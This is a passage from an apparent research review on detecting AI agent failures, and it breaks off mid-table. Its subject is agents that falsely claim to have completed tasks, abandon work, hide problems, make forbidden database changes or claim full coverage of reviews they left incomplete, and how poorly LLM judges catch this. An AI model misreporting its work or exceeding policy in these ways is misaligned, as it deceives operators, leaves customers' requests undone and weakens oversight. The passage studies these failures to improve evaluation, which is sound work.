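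High agreement shows that the patterns detect claims of completion, but not that those claims are false, because a run can fail the end-state check for other reasons. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an airline agent that cancelled a reservation although the airline's policy didn't allow it. If such an agent tells the customer that the reservation has been cancelled, the statement is true, but the run would count as a false success because the final state is wrong. The agent did forbidden work, which is different from abandoning the task. In Im's airline runs without added safeguards, agents changed the database in 19.3% of runs although the task called for no change.

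The end-state check also makes mistakes. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 112 tau2-bench retail runs by the model Kimi K2.6. The experts disagreed with the benchmark in 11 cases, eight of which were successes marked as failures. In one example from the audit, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answers $708, but the check looks for "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights.

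If Kimi failed as often as the agents in Advani's retail data (22%), the benchmark marked about 25 of the 112 runs as failures. Eight incorrect marks would be about a third of those. This estimate is rough because Kimi may have failed more or less often.

In the other three disagreements, the benchmark passed a run that the experts failed. In one of them, the agent abandoned the task. The customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without using the return tool. This left the database unchanged, which was the expected end state, so the run passed.

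"False success" in Advani's figures means that the agent reported completion and the benchmark scored the result as wrong. The label covers agents that never did the work, some that did the wrong work, and a few that made no mistake.

### How often agents make such claims

The share of failures that were false successes depended heavily on the kind of service:

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
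|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The share of failures that the agent falsely claimed to have completed also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers. Advani found that Qwen tended to argue in its reasoning that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

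The telecom result suggests a defence against false claims of completion. In the airline and retail domains of *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), only the agent has tools, while in telecom the simulated customer also has a phone to check and adjust. In one sample task, the phone shows "No Service" because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is out of place. The agent asks the customer to turn off airplane mode, and the customer reports that there is still no signal. The conversation continues until reseating the SIM card restores the connection. The customer is instructed to consider the problem solved only when the status bar shows a signal, so the customer would immediately contradict a premature claim of success.

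Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because only one domain is of this kind, and it produced only 15 false successes. Two other differences probably contribute.

First, the search patterns suit refunds and bookings better than phone repairs. In the sample conversation, the agent ends by saying it is glad that reseating the card resolved the issue. This message matches neither list, so it would count as ambiguous after a failed repair. But even if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the share would rise only to 21%, less than half the airline figure.

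Second, the scoring differs between the telecom and airline domains. Barres and colleagues score telecom tasks only on whether certain conditions hold at the end, such as the phone being connected, so an agent that fixes the phone but also does something forbidden may pass. In the airline domain, a forbidden change fails the run, and an agent that truthfully reports making the change is counted as a false success. The customer's ability to check probably reduces false claims, but the effect is likely smaller than the gap between 3% and 45% suggests.

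### False successes compared with true ones

Advani tested five judges on a sample of 295 runs, with about 95 false successes and about 105 each of true successes and honest failures. Each judge answered whether the agent had completed the task and gave its confidence from 0 to 1. The judge's failure score for a run was that confidence if it answered no, and 1 minus that confidence if it answered yes. For example, a judge that was 90% confident the agent had completed the task gave a failure score of 0.1.

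The study used five prompts. The first gave the full transcript, the second left out the closing message, and the third added a checklist of five criteria. The fourth removed everything the agent had written but kept the user's requests, the tool calls and the results. The fifth asked the judge to go through the run turn by turn. Three judges were also tested with the benchmark's own task specification, which included the actions the agent should have taken. The table gives the AUROC for telling false successes from true ones.

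| Judge | Full transcript | Checklist | Turn by turn | No closing message | Agent's prose removed | Specification added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.576 | 0.590 | 0.640 | 0.605 | 0.632 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.517 | 0.535 | 0.551 | 0.545 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.528 |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.494 | 0.458 | 0.521 | 0.545 | 0.529 |
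| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.522 | 0.513 | 0.554 | 0.550 | – |

With this many runs, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.08, so most of the results in the table are indistinguishable from guessing. Sonnet's 0.640 is probably better than chance, but it is the best of 28 results, so it may be partly due to luck.

The last column is the strongest evidence against the judges. The specification lists the actions the agent should have taken, and the transcript lists those it did take, so comparing them should be nearly routine. Sonnet scored 0.632 with the specification and 0.640 without the closing message, from which Advani concludes that the judges have the information but fail to use it. The closer comparison is with Sonnet's 0.576 on the full transcript alone, so the specification may have helped a little, but much less than it should have.

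Flaws in the test could also have lowered the scores, but mislabelled runs can't explain much of the result. Even if a third of the runs labelled false successes were real successes, a perfect judge would score about 0.83.

Judges may also mark correct refusals as failures. Under the benchmark's policies, refusing a request sometimes counts as a true success. A judge without the policy might reasonably answer no when asked, "Did the agent successfully complete the user's task?" The judge's checklist even includes looking for refusals and handovers. Advani doesn't report how many correct refusals the sample contained. Im's results suggest the effect is small, though, because a GPT-4.1 mini judge marked only one of 22 correct refusals as a failure.

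The judges may also have read shortened transcripts. Advani cut tool results to 300 characters when preparing text for the classifiers, and doesn't say whether the judges read the same version. Shortening could have removed important details, since tool results in Im's runs averaged 663 characters for the airline and 976 for the shop. However, when Im gave judges complete transcripts instead of shortened ones, their agreement with human labels hardly changed.

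None of these flaws seems large enough to explain why the judges in this study could barely tell false claims of success from true ones.

### Whether confident wording misleads judges

Advani proposes that judges take a confident closing message as evidence that the work is done. Much of the support comes from comparing agents that falsely claimed success with agents that admitted failing. Across all 25 combinations of judge and prompt, the AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, so the judges usually gave the higher failure score to the agent that had admitted failing.

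However, false successes and honest failures are both failures, so a perfect judge of completion would answer no in every case with equal confidence and score 0.5. A judge could even be right every time and score 0. This would happen if it answered no with 99% confidence when the agent admits failure and with 90% confidence when it has to find the failure in the tool calls, because every false success would then get a lower failure score than every honest failure. The low AUROC shows that an admission makes judges more certain of failure, which is reasonable, but it doesn't by itself show that they accept false claims.

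A small experiment gives better evidence because it changed only the wording. GPT-4o rewrote the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident reports of success and left the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases (24%). Confident wording therefore misleads judges in some cases, but most of their verdicts stayed the same.

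Averaged over the five judges, leaving out the agent's closing message raised the AUROC for false against true successes only from 0.53 to 0.56, and removing all the agent's prose gave 0.54. This suggests that the closing message wasn't the main problem. Agents that succeed also sound confident, so wording can't separate the two groups. A judge has to notice that a tool call is missing or wrong. The transcript doesn't show the database, but it lists the calls, so a judge could notice that an agent announced a refund without requesting one. These judges mostly missed such errors, even when all the agent's prose was removed.

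### What the AppWorld comparison measures

Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, where an agent ends its run by recording "success" or "fail" in a database. Automated tests separately check whether it did the task. Because the claim is a database entry, this version of the study doesn't need the search patterns.

The 8,190 available runs came from four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, in four agent designs. Two of the designs never recorded "fail", so Advani left them out, along with every run that recorded no status. That left 1,879 failed runs. In 1,425 of them (75.8%) the agent had claimed success, and in the other 454 it had admitted failure.

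Three judges then assessed 100 runs of each kind. They read only the sequence of calls, such as a request to view a shopping cart, and in some conditions the task instruction. GPT-4o with a checklist had the best AUROC, 0.537, and Sonnet 4.5 with the same checklist had the worst, 0.274. Advani presents 0.537 as a failure of the judges.

But this test contained no successes. A judge that gave all 200 runs the same rating with the same confidence would score 0.5, whether it correctly rated them as failures or wrongly rated them as complete. GPT-4o's score of 0.537 is compatible with either, so it is not evidence that judges miss failures.

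The same problem affects the classifier that Advani trained on these runs, which scored 0.953 on tasks it had not seen. It learned to distinguish failed agents that claim success from failed agents that admit failure, so it predicts what an agent will report. An operator can already read that report in the status field and needs to know whether a claim of success is true.

The two designs recorded "success" 2,014 times; 1,425 of these claims were false and 589 were true. Comparing the two groups would have tested whether the judges and the classifier could tell false claims of success from true ones.

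The exclusions also removed the clearest cases of abandonment, the runs that stopped without a status. Of these 3,120 runs, 1,042 came from the two designs that Advani studied. If all 1,042 count as failures, false successes fall from 75.8% to 49% of failures, and runs without a status make up another 36%. The study didn't test judges on these runs, but an operator would hardly need a judge to find them, since an empty status field is easy to detect.

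### Small text classifiers

The classifiers for tau2-bench were trained for a more relevant task, telling false successes from true ones. The simplest counts the words and two-word phrases in a run, giving more weight to those found in few runs. Logistic regression then adds up a positive or negative weight for each. Advani also tried boosted decision trees on the same counts, and DeBERTa, a small language model with 184 million parameters.

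| AUROC on runs from | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random split | 0.913 | 0.940 | 0.933 |
| An agent model not in training | 0.904 | 0.913 | 0.895 |
| Tasks not in training | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.827 |
| The other domain (airline or retail) | 0.696 | 0.665 | 0.660 |

Comparisons with the judges usually use the third row, where the score is about 0.83 against the judges' 0.64. Even the simplest classifier beats the judges there, but some of its success may come from shortcuts.

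Advani defined false successes as runs containing a phrase that claims completion, while a true success may end with any wording. A classifier can therefore improve its score by recognising these phrases without knowing whether the claim is true. When Advani removed the 30 most useful words and phrases, the boosted trees' score fell only from 0.940 to 0.939, and training on everything except the closing message still gave 0.924. So the classifier uses more than the labelling phrases. But the 0.940 comes from the random split, where training and test runs can share tasks, so the classifier could also have learned which tasks agents usually fail.

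A detector could also use a run's domain as a shortcut. Telecom accounts for 44% of the true successes but only 15 of the 616 false ones. A rule that simply ranked telecom runs as more likely to be true successes than the rest would have an AUROC of about 0.71. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, similarly warn that much of the reported success of failure detectors comes from simple regularities, such as failed runs being longer.

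But this can't explain the classifier's whole lead, because it scored 0.834 on the same sample the judges were scored on, which Advani describes as balanced across domains. That comparison is fair as long as none of those runs were in the classifier's training data.

Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, averaged about 0.70 at best, not far above Sonnet's 0.64. Adding 50 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised logistic regression's score to 0.79, and adding 100 raised it to 0.83. An operator would first have to find those examples by checking the real outcomes.

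The rewriting experiment also exposed a weakness in the classifier. An honest failure rewritten to end with a confident claim of success is by definition a false success, so a good classifier should flag it. The boosted trees' score crossed the 0.5 threshold in only ten of the 50 rewritten runs. Advani counts those ten as cases where the rewriting fooled the classifier, but the runs it probably left unflagged are the larger concern.

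Advani recommends the classifiers only for choosing which runs people should review, and their value for that depends on how rare false successes are.

### Newer judges

The judges in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for current models. Im's November 2026 study is the closest to a replication. It covers 2,160 airline and retail runs from tau2-bench by agents based on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

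The main judge was GPT-4.1 mini, which read the transcript and tool calls but not the company's policy. It rated as successful 929 of the 1,007 runs that failed the end-state check (92.3%), and rated as unsuccessful 17 of the 1,153 that passed the check. These counts give an AUROC of 0.53 for detecting failure, in line with Advani's weaker judges. The judge gave the same verdict on 98.2% of runs when it rated them twice.

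The runs the judge passed included a clear case of abandonment, which the end-state check failed. A retail agent tried to carry out a valid cancellation and return, but a faulty safeguard kept rejecting its attempts. The agent gave up and ended the conversation without making the changes.

To rule out errors in the benchmark, Im and a colleague labelled 120 runs without seeing any automated verdict. They also gave the complete transcripts of these runs to two larger judges, GPT-4.1 and the newer reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol. The percentages below are calculated from Im's figures, weighted to represent all 2,160 runs. The last column counts runs in which the agent made a change the policy forbade.

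| Judge | Failed runs it passed | Successful runs it failed | Forbidden changes it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89% | 2% | 10 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 89% | 0% | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 9% | 9 of 11 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 79% | 8% | 10 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30% | 23% | 6 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0% | 74% | 0 of 11 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was much better than the older judges. Without the policy, it caught 70% of failures, and its verdicts correspond to an AUROC of about 0.73, higher than any result in Advani's judge tests. The comparison is rough because the runs differ and Im's figure covers every kind of failure, but it supports the optimists' expectation that more capable judges will notice more failures.

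A judge can't recognise a forbidden cancellation without knowing the policy. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it also marked about three quarters of the successful runs as failures. It became stricter but no better at telling good runs from bad ones, and its AUROC fell to about 0.63.

These results come from 120 runs, one company's models and one basic prompt, and a different prompt might have made better use of the policy. The two annotators worked at the same company, and in 84% of cases they initially agreed on whether the agent had handled the task correctly. Their labels also don't separate false claims from other failures, so the results don't measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol detects false claims in particular.

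### Newer agents

Better agents still make false claims. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review large collections of files, such as the source code of a billing service. A program recorded which files each agent had opened, and a single distinctive line from a file was enough to count it as opened.

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They explicitly claimed to have covered everything in 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted that the review was incomplete in 19.6%. Claude Fable 5 claimed full coverage in 73.6% of its incomplete reviews, GPT-5.6 Sol in 57.6%, and Grok 4.6 in 9.8%, though Grok 4.6 didn't mention the gap in another 65.9%.

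The tasks were deliberately demanding, so these rates won't apply to all agent work. But the pattern fits earlier evidence from *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), in which agents that couldn't download a file often hid the problem and made up an answer.

Smyth and colleagues' definition of a false claim is closer to task abandonment than Advani's. They count a claim as false only if the agent's own record contradicts it, so a truthful report of a wrong action doesn't count. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

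The reviews that didn't mention the gap are harder for a judge to catch because they contain no false statement about coverage. A judge that checks only whether each claim is true would miss the gap. Smyth and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to sort the reports, but they gave it the program's list of opened and unopened files, so it didn't have to discover from a transcript that an agent had skipped part of the work.

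## Whether more evidence or narrower checks close the gap

A better model can correct a judge's misreading of the record. If the record doesn't show what happened, the operator has to supply more evidence or check the result directly.

### Judges that read only the transcript

Naagarajan and Streif ran an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, through 660 conversations on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. It completed the task in only 64. In most of the 596 failures, the agent abandoned a task that was still achievable, either by stopping or by handing the customer to a human. Naagarajan and Streif replayed the runs against the database and found an action that put the goal out of reach in only 66 of them.

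The judge was Mistral-Small-24B, another open model. It read each full transcript and returned a score from 0 to 100 for whether the run had failed. It gave 640 runs a score of 100, including all 64 successes. The other 20 runs, all failures, got 0. The judge was therefore right about 576 runs, whereas calling every run a failure would have been right about 596. Its AUROC was 0.483.

Scores with only two values can hide finer distinctions, so Naagarajan and Streif also asked the judge for a yes or no and used the probability it assigned to failure as the score. This gave 642 distinct scores, but the AUROC fell to 0.433, with a 95% interval from 0.358 to 0.501. On average, the judge assigned a slightly higher probability of failure to runs that had succeeded than to runs that had failed.

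Naagarajan and Streif argue that the transcript often doesn't show whether a run succeeded. Success depends on the final state of the database, some tasks require no change to it, and a successful run can end in the same polite handover as an abandoned one. They tested only one judge with one prompt, so they don't treat the result as the limit of what judges can do.

The transcripts contained some clues that this judge didn't use, so missing evidence can't be the whole explanation. Counting the steps in each run gave an AUROC of 0.716. Step counts worked much better for the airline (0.769) than for the shop (0.585), but even the lower figure is higher than the judge's. In Advani's tests, too, adding the task specification raised the best judge's score only to 0.632.

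### Judges that see the screen

Phone agents leave richer evidence because each step produces a screenshot. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs by four agents in 68 Android apps. Two to four graduate students labelled each run, with an average pairwise agreement of 88.4%, and settled disagreements by discussion. The final labels were 492 successes and 439 failures.

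Wang and colleagues combined six judging methods with five models: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GLM-4.6V. They adapted five methods from earlier benchmarks and wrote the sixth, a simple baseline. The last two columns below are calculated from the published recall and balanced accuracy.

| Method | Evidence | Accuracy across the five models | Failed runs passed by GPT-5-mini | Successes rejected by GPT-5-mini |
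|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3, final state | Last screenshot, list of screen elements | 76–84% | 7% | 38% |
| A3, essential states | Screenshots, checked against sub-goals | 78–84% | 6% | 36% |
| AgentRewardBench | Last screenshot, screen elements, summary of steps | 83–89% | 9% | 25% |
| AndroidArena | Text record of actions and screen elements | 79–88% | 12% | 11% |
| SPA-Bench | All screenshots, with actions marked | 80–91% | 15% | 4% |
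| Simple baseline | Actions and up to 48 screenshots | 85–91% | 14% | 5% |

With GPT-5-mini, the two most accurate methods show the judge most or all of the screenshots. They were more accurate because they rejected far fewer real successes, but they also passed about twice as many failed runs as the method that shows only the last screen. The prompts also differ, so the screenshots may not explain all of this. Still, an operator looking for abandoned tasks could miss more of them with the more accurate judge.

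Wang and colleagues also varied the evidence while keeping the baseline method fixed. GPT-5-mini judged 87.1% of cases correctly with three screenshots, and 89.9% when it also had the agent's reasoning and the list of screen elements. With sixteen screenshots and no extra text, its accuracy was 91.2%. Using 192 much smaller screenshots at about the same total cost lowered accuracy to 86.6%, so extra evidence helps only if the judge can still read it.

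To study the errors, Wang and colleagues picked out the runs that at least four of the five adapted methods had misjudged. There were 48 such runs with GPT-5-mini and 78 with Qwen. The main types were:

- Surface match. The agent had to find the cheapest flight from Hong Kong to London. It reached a page of results for the right route and date but never identified the cheapest flight, and the judges passed it. This type accounted for 8 of the GPT-5-mini errors and 17 of the Qwen errors.
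- Partial completion. The agent typed a note with the right name and text but never saved it. There were 5 errors of this type with GPT-5-mini and 27 with Qwen.
- Violated constraint. The task was to find the nearest car park, and the judges accepted any car park. The counts were again 5 and 27.
- Reliance on the last screen. The agent created the requested folder and then moved to another screen, so the judges wrongly rejected the run. This happened 12 times with GPT-5-mini and once with Qwen.

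The flight search and the unsaved note are cases of stopping early, a form of abandonment. By contrast, relying on the last screen produces false alarms about finished work.

The choice of model also matters. Of Qwen's 78 shared errors, 71 were failed runs that it passed, compared with 18 of GPT-5-mini's 48. Across all six methods, the choice of method explained 49% of the variation in accuracy and the choice of model 21%. Without the two A3 methods, which were the weakest, method explained 11% and model 49%.

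The comparison with the tau-bench judge overstates these judges' large advantage, because the students labelled the runs from the same kind of evidence the judges used. Both could miss a failure that left no trace on the screen. Some of the tasks came from AndroidWorld, a benchmark whose programs inspect the phone's actual state. On those runs, the programs agreed with the human labels 94.6% of the time.

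### When the conversation seems to have gone well

Customer satisfaction did not help identify successful conversations in *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026). Three people rated 150 tau2-bench conversations between a simulated customer and versions of an agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.5. They read only the spoken messages and judged how the service felt. They rated 40 conversations as satisfying, with at least 5 points out of 7. The agent had failed the task in 23 of those (57.5%), nearly the same as the failure rate in the whole sample (57.3%).

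Bodhwani and colleagues deliberately impaired some versions of the agent. One could take only six steps, so its conversations broke off before the work was done. It completed none of its tasks, yet the raters gave it an average of 4.64 points, a higher average than seven of the eight versions without severe limits received. That average is based on few ratings, because the 150 conversations were spread over 12 versions, but it suggests that people who see only the conversation can miss abandonment as easily as a program can.

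The study also compared two kinds of LLM rater on about 3,700 runs by 25 agents from six companies. One played an ordinary shopper and read only the spoken messages. The other also read the tool calls and the customer's goal, and scored whether the agent had followed policy and resolved the request. The shopper rater separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.49, and the better-informed rater reached 0.73.

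Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's reliability depends on its access to evidence rather than the model's capability. Their experiment doesn't fully support this, because the two raters also answered different questions. A shopper who is asked to rate how pleasant a chat was has no reason to penalise a missing refund, even if they can see the tool calls.

The better-informed judge still made many mistakes. It passed 1,460 runs, of which 292 had failed. It caught about 80% of the 1,485 failed runs, but it also rejected nearly half of the successful ones.

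A judge from a different company than the agent's might avoid some of these mistakes. Bodhwani and colleagues don't report how often such a judge caught the 23 failures that satisfied the human raters. The nearest figures are for two judges that apparently scored the same 150 conversations. Claude Opus 4.8, from the same company as the agent, passed 63 conversations, 30 of which were actually failures. GPT-5.5 passed 57, of which 29 were failures. Each would have missed about a third of the 86 failures in the sample. The outside judge had no obvious advantage, though the two aren't exactly comparable because GPT-5.5's pass mark was one point lower to offset its harsher grading.

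Automated judges caught the agent's error in one run and missed it in another. In an airline run, the simulated customer thanked the agent and left although the rebooking was wrong, and GPT-5.4 gave the run 1 point out of 7. In a retail run, a customer wanted every pending T-shirt order changed to a purple T-shirt. The agent said both changes were complete, but it had left a pending order unchanged. Human raters gave the run 5.5 points, and the judge that could read the tool calls gave it 7.

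### Simple rules for translations

The simplest narrow check scores any empty output 0, as Tencent's team does for its translation judges. This would remove the positive scores that COMET gives to blank outputs. But if the check tests only whole documents, a model can leave ten of a contract's twelve paragraphs blank and still pass. The check also misses every failure that contains text.

Language identification can catch some of those cases. A program such as fastText estimates which language a text is in, and the operator compares the result with the language requested. This catches a faithful translation into the wrong language, a copy of the source, and an English refusal when the user wanted German, but it misses a refusal written in German.

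Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, combined language identification with a search for words such as "explanation", "indicate" and "analysis", which often appear when a model comments on its own translation. They call the result the clean translation rate:

clean rate = (N − |E ∪ W|) / N

N is the number of outputs, E is the set of outputs containing the listed words, and W is the set of outputs that fastText classifies as being in a wrong language with more than 60% confidence. An output in both sets counts once.

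The clean rate depended heavily on the prompt. Gemma 3 27B's rate was 2.7% when the prompt contained only the source text and the names of the two languages. Telling it to output only the translation raised the rate to 96.8%. Most of the unclean outputs were probably not abandoned tasks. In Qian and Scherrer's example, Gemma translates a sentence about oil prices into Czech and then explains its choice of words in English.

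Such notes can also cause false positives in the language check. With the shorter prompt, the check flagged 31.8% of Gemma's outputs, and the published rates imply that all of them also contained the listed words. Many may have been Czech or German translations followed by a long note in English.

The word search also produces false alarms. Even with the strictest prompt, it flagged between 2.6% and 3.3% of outputs for ten of the 13 model settings. Such similar rates from very different models suggest that it often flags correct translations of texts that use a word like "analysis". Qian and Scherrer checked outputs by hand to confirm which prompt was cleanest, but they give no error rates for the word search.

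### Asking the same questions of the source and the translation

Rules about length, language and vocabulary ignore what the text means. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *ASKQE*, describe a check on meaning, designed for an English speaker who can't read the translation. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the facts in the English source, and a smaller model discards any that the source doesn't support.
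2. Llama 3 70B writes questions that the source can answer, usually three or four per sentence.
3. Google Translate turns the translation back into English, and Llama answers each question twice, once from the source and once from this back-translation.
4. A program measures how similar the two answers are and averages the result over all the questions.

If the source gives a dose of five milligrams and the translation gives fifty, a question about the dose will have a different answer in each text, and the user can see where they differ.

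Ki and colleagues tested the method on medical translations in which professionals had marked errors. When it compared answers by word overlap, its decisions to accept or reject a translation matched the human annotations in 75.8% of cases, compared with 68.9% for the best competing metric. The average scores were close, at 0.736 for translations with only neutral annotations and 0.688 for those with a critical error.

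These were errors within real translations. An abandoned translation should often be easier to detect, because a blank or a refusal contains no answers to the questions. But the questions all come from the source, so they don't cover material that exists only in the translation. If a translation correctly says when the museum opens and then invents a cloakroom, the question about opening hours still gets the right answer. Translating the output back into English can also hide that it was in the wrong language.

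The table applies the four checks to an English text that a user wants translated into German. Most entries are inferences from how the checks work, because their developers didn't test these cases.

| Output | Empty-output rule | Language identification | Clean translation rate | AskQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty line | Caught | Probably missed | Probably missed | Caught |
| Refusal in English | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
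| Refusal in German | Missed | Missed | Usually missed | Caught |
| Answer to the text, in German | Missed | Missed | Usually missed | Sometimes caught |
| Faithful translation into Dutch | Missed | Caught | Caught | Probably missed |
| Faithful opening, invented ending | Missed | Missed | Usually missed | Probably missed |

AskQE may miss that a model answered a question instead of translating it, because the answer tends to repeat much of the question. Llama would find "Australia" in both the source and the back-translation when asked which country the banned films concern. None of the four checks would reliably catch the invented ending. Generating questions from the back-translation as well might catch it, because the source doesn't contain the answer to a question about the cloakroom.

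### Why rules miss failures nobody expected

A rule looks for a trace that its author expects failures to leave, so it misses failures that don't leave that trace. Bodhwani and colleagues tested a free check that records whether a conversation reached a normal end. On the impaired agents, which failed mostly because conversations were cut short, the check ranked the 12 versions slightly better than the LLM judge did. Its rank correlation with their true success rates was 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the judge. On ordinary runs by the 25 agents, it caught only 3.5% of the 1,485 failures, because the other failed conversations had ended normally.

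Naagarajan and Streif had a similar result with a detector that looks for agents stuck in loops by counting identical tool calls and repeated sequences of tools. It found such repetition in only 27.2% of the failed runs, and in 14.1% of the successful ones. Most of the agents that failed had given up, and an agent that gives up early has little chance to repeat itself. Searching for phrases that signal giving up did little better, with an AUROC of 0.594 on a separate set of runs.

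An alternative to adding more rules is to describe successful runs and flag whatever looks different. Naagarajan and Streif did this with the agent's activations, the numbers inside the model just before each step. From successful runs they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each of the d activations. The score of a step with activations h is

z = √( (1/d) × Σ ((hᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)² )

and a run's score is that of its most unusual step. If every activation lay exactly two standard deviations from its mean, z would be 2.

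The activation-based measure reached an AUROC of 0.787 on the 660 runs without using any examples of failure. A comparable measure based on the text of the transcripts reached only 0.551, so the activations contained evidence of failure that a judge reading the transcript could not access. But only someone who runs the model can record its activations, each new kind of task needs its own successful runs for comparison, and an unusual success also gets a high score. The AUROC was also lower, at 0.624, on a separate set of failures in which no tool had returned an error.

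### Inspecting the end state

An end-state check for the saved file would have caught the unsaved note that the phone judges accepted. But Wang and colleagues point out that someone has to build such a check for every task.

Even established checks sometimes rely on a language model's judgment. For tau2-bench's retail tasks, a model also judges whether certain statements about the run are true, although its verdict counts only if the database is correct. In the runs that Bodhwani and colleagues collected, the model's verdict changed the result in 113 of 2,537 cases (4.5%).

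The larger gap is in procedure. Cao and colleagues found procedural violations in 27 to 78% of the runs that tau-bench had passed. Suppose a shop's policy requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before issuing a refund. An agent that skips this step has abandoned part of its assignment, but it leaves the same refund in the database as one that follows the policy.

Tasks that call for no change are another weak point. For example, the retail run passed even though the agent transferred the customer without processing the returns.

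A program could search the log for missing steps, such as a refund with no identity check before it, but this check covers only the procedures somebody has written down. Wang and colleagues point to another option, newer judges that operate the phone themselves to gather evidence. Such a judge could open the folder and find that the note is missing, but it would still need the log and the policy to detect a skipped identity check.

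## How the rarity of abandonment changes what a detection rate is worth

Few tasks have an end-state check, so operators often rely on a judge's average score or on the outputs it flags. How useful these are depends on how often models abandon their tasks. If a model abandons only a few translations and leaves them blank, the average score hardly changes. And when abandonment is rare, most of a judge's flags can be false alarms even if the judge catches most of the real cases.

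### How much abandonment an average can hide

Lavie and colleagues estimated how large the gap between two translation systems' average scores must be to be meaningful. For each pair of systems, they tested whether human raters saw a significant difference, then fitted a curve that predicts this from the gap in a judge's scores. The middle column below gives the gap at which the prediction reaches 80% confidence. The last column gives the gap at which the judge's own scores probably differ by more than chance.

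| Judge (scale) | Gap that humans would probably confirm | Gap that is probably not chance |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (0–100) | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 (0–100) | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| COMET-22 (0–1) | 0.017 | 0.0041 |
| COMETKiwi (0–1) | 0.048 | 0.0046 |

These gaps can be combined with the scores that Zouhar and colleagues measured for blank and wrong-language output, a calculation that neither team made. COMET-22 gave real English-to-German translations an average of 0.837 and blanks 0.335. The share of blanks that lowers the average by 0.017 is therefore

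0.017 / (0.837 − 0.335) = 3.4%

A system could leave 19 of the 558 test segments empty before its average score fell that far. Output in the wrong language is much easier to hide. Ukrainian instead of Russian scored 0.797 against 0.853, so a system could output Ukrainian in about 30% of segments, or 630 of 2,075. With COMETKiwi and German-to-English translation, a system could leave 19% of segments empty.

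These shares are only illustrative, because the scores come from the 2023 test set and the gaps come from harder texts in 14 language pairs that didn't include English to German. The curve also describes ordinary differences between systems, whereas human raters would notice a blank at once. A significance test on COMET-22's own scores could detect a smaller share of blanks, about 0.8%, but it wouldn't show whether a lower score came from blanks or from slightly worse translations throughout.

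Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the scores of blanks and wrong-language output to 0 before averaging. The share that can go unnoticed then falls from 30% to 2% for wrong-language output, but only from 3.4% to 2% for blanks. Even if a judge scores every abandoned segment correctly, its average can't reveal rare abandonment, so an operator has to count the cases separately.

### From recall to precision

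Counting cases means flagging individual outputs, and then precision depends on prevalence. If π is the prevalence, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of sound outputs that the judge flags, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

If abandonment becomes rarer but cases are otherwise similar, a judge's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same, while its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, falls. At one setting, the detector that Naagarajan and Streif built catches 63.2% of failures and flags 10% of successful runs. If 90% of runs fail, as in their main set, 98% of such a detector's flags are correct. They calculate that this falls to 25% when 5% of runs fail and to 6% when 1% do.

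*HALLMARK* (2026) reports the same problem for programs that look for invented references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are invented, the best independent verifier, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has a precision of about 16%. The most aggressive verifiers catch at least 87% of invented references, but fewer than one in 35 of their flags is correct, which implies that they also flag at least 60% of genuine references. Changing the prevalence from 1% to 5% left the verifiers in almost the same order, because the order depends on the ratio of recall to false-alarm rate. A benchmark can therefore identify the better of two judges without showing whether either is good enough to use.

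### The classifier and the judge on equal terms

Prevalence also distorts the comparison behind Advani's advice to use small classifiers instead of LLM judges. Advani reports how many false successes each method catches when it flags a fixed share of runs. The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, which was the best judge setup tested. The prevalence columns are calculated from the other figures.

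| Runs flagged | Classifier: recall | Precision | Implied prevalence | Judge: recall | Precision | Implied prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 7% | 6% | 56% | 47% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 7% | 13% | 58% | 45% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 7% | 25% | 55% | 44% |

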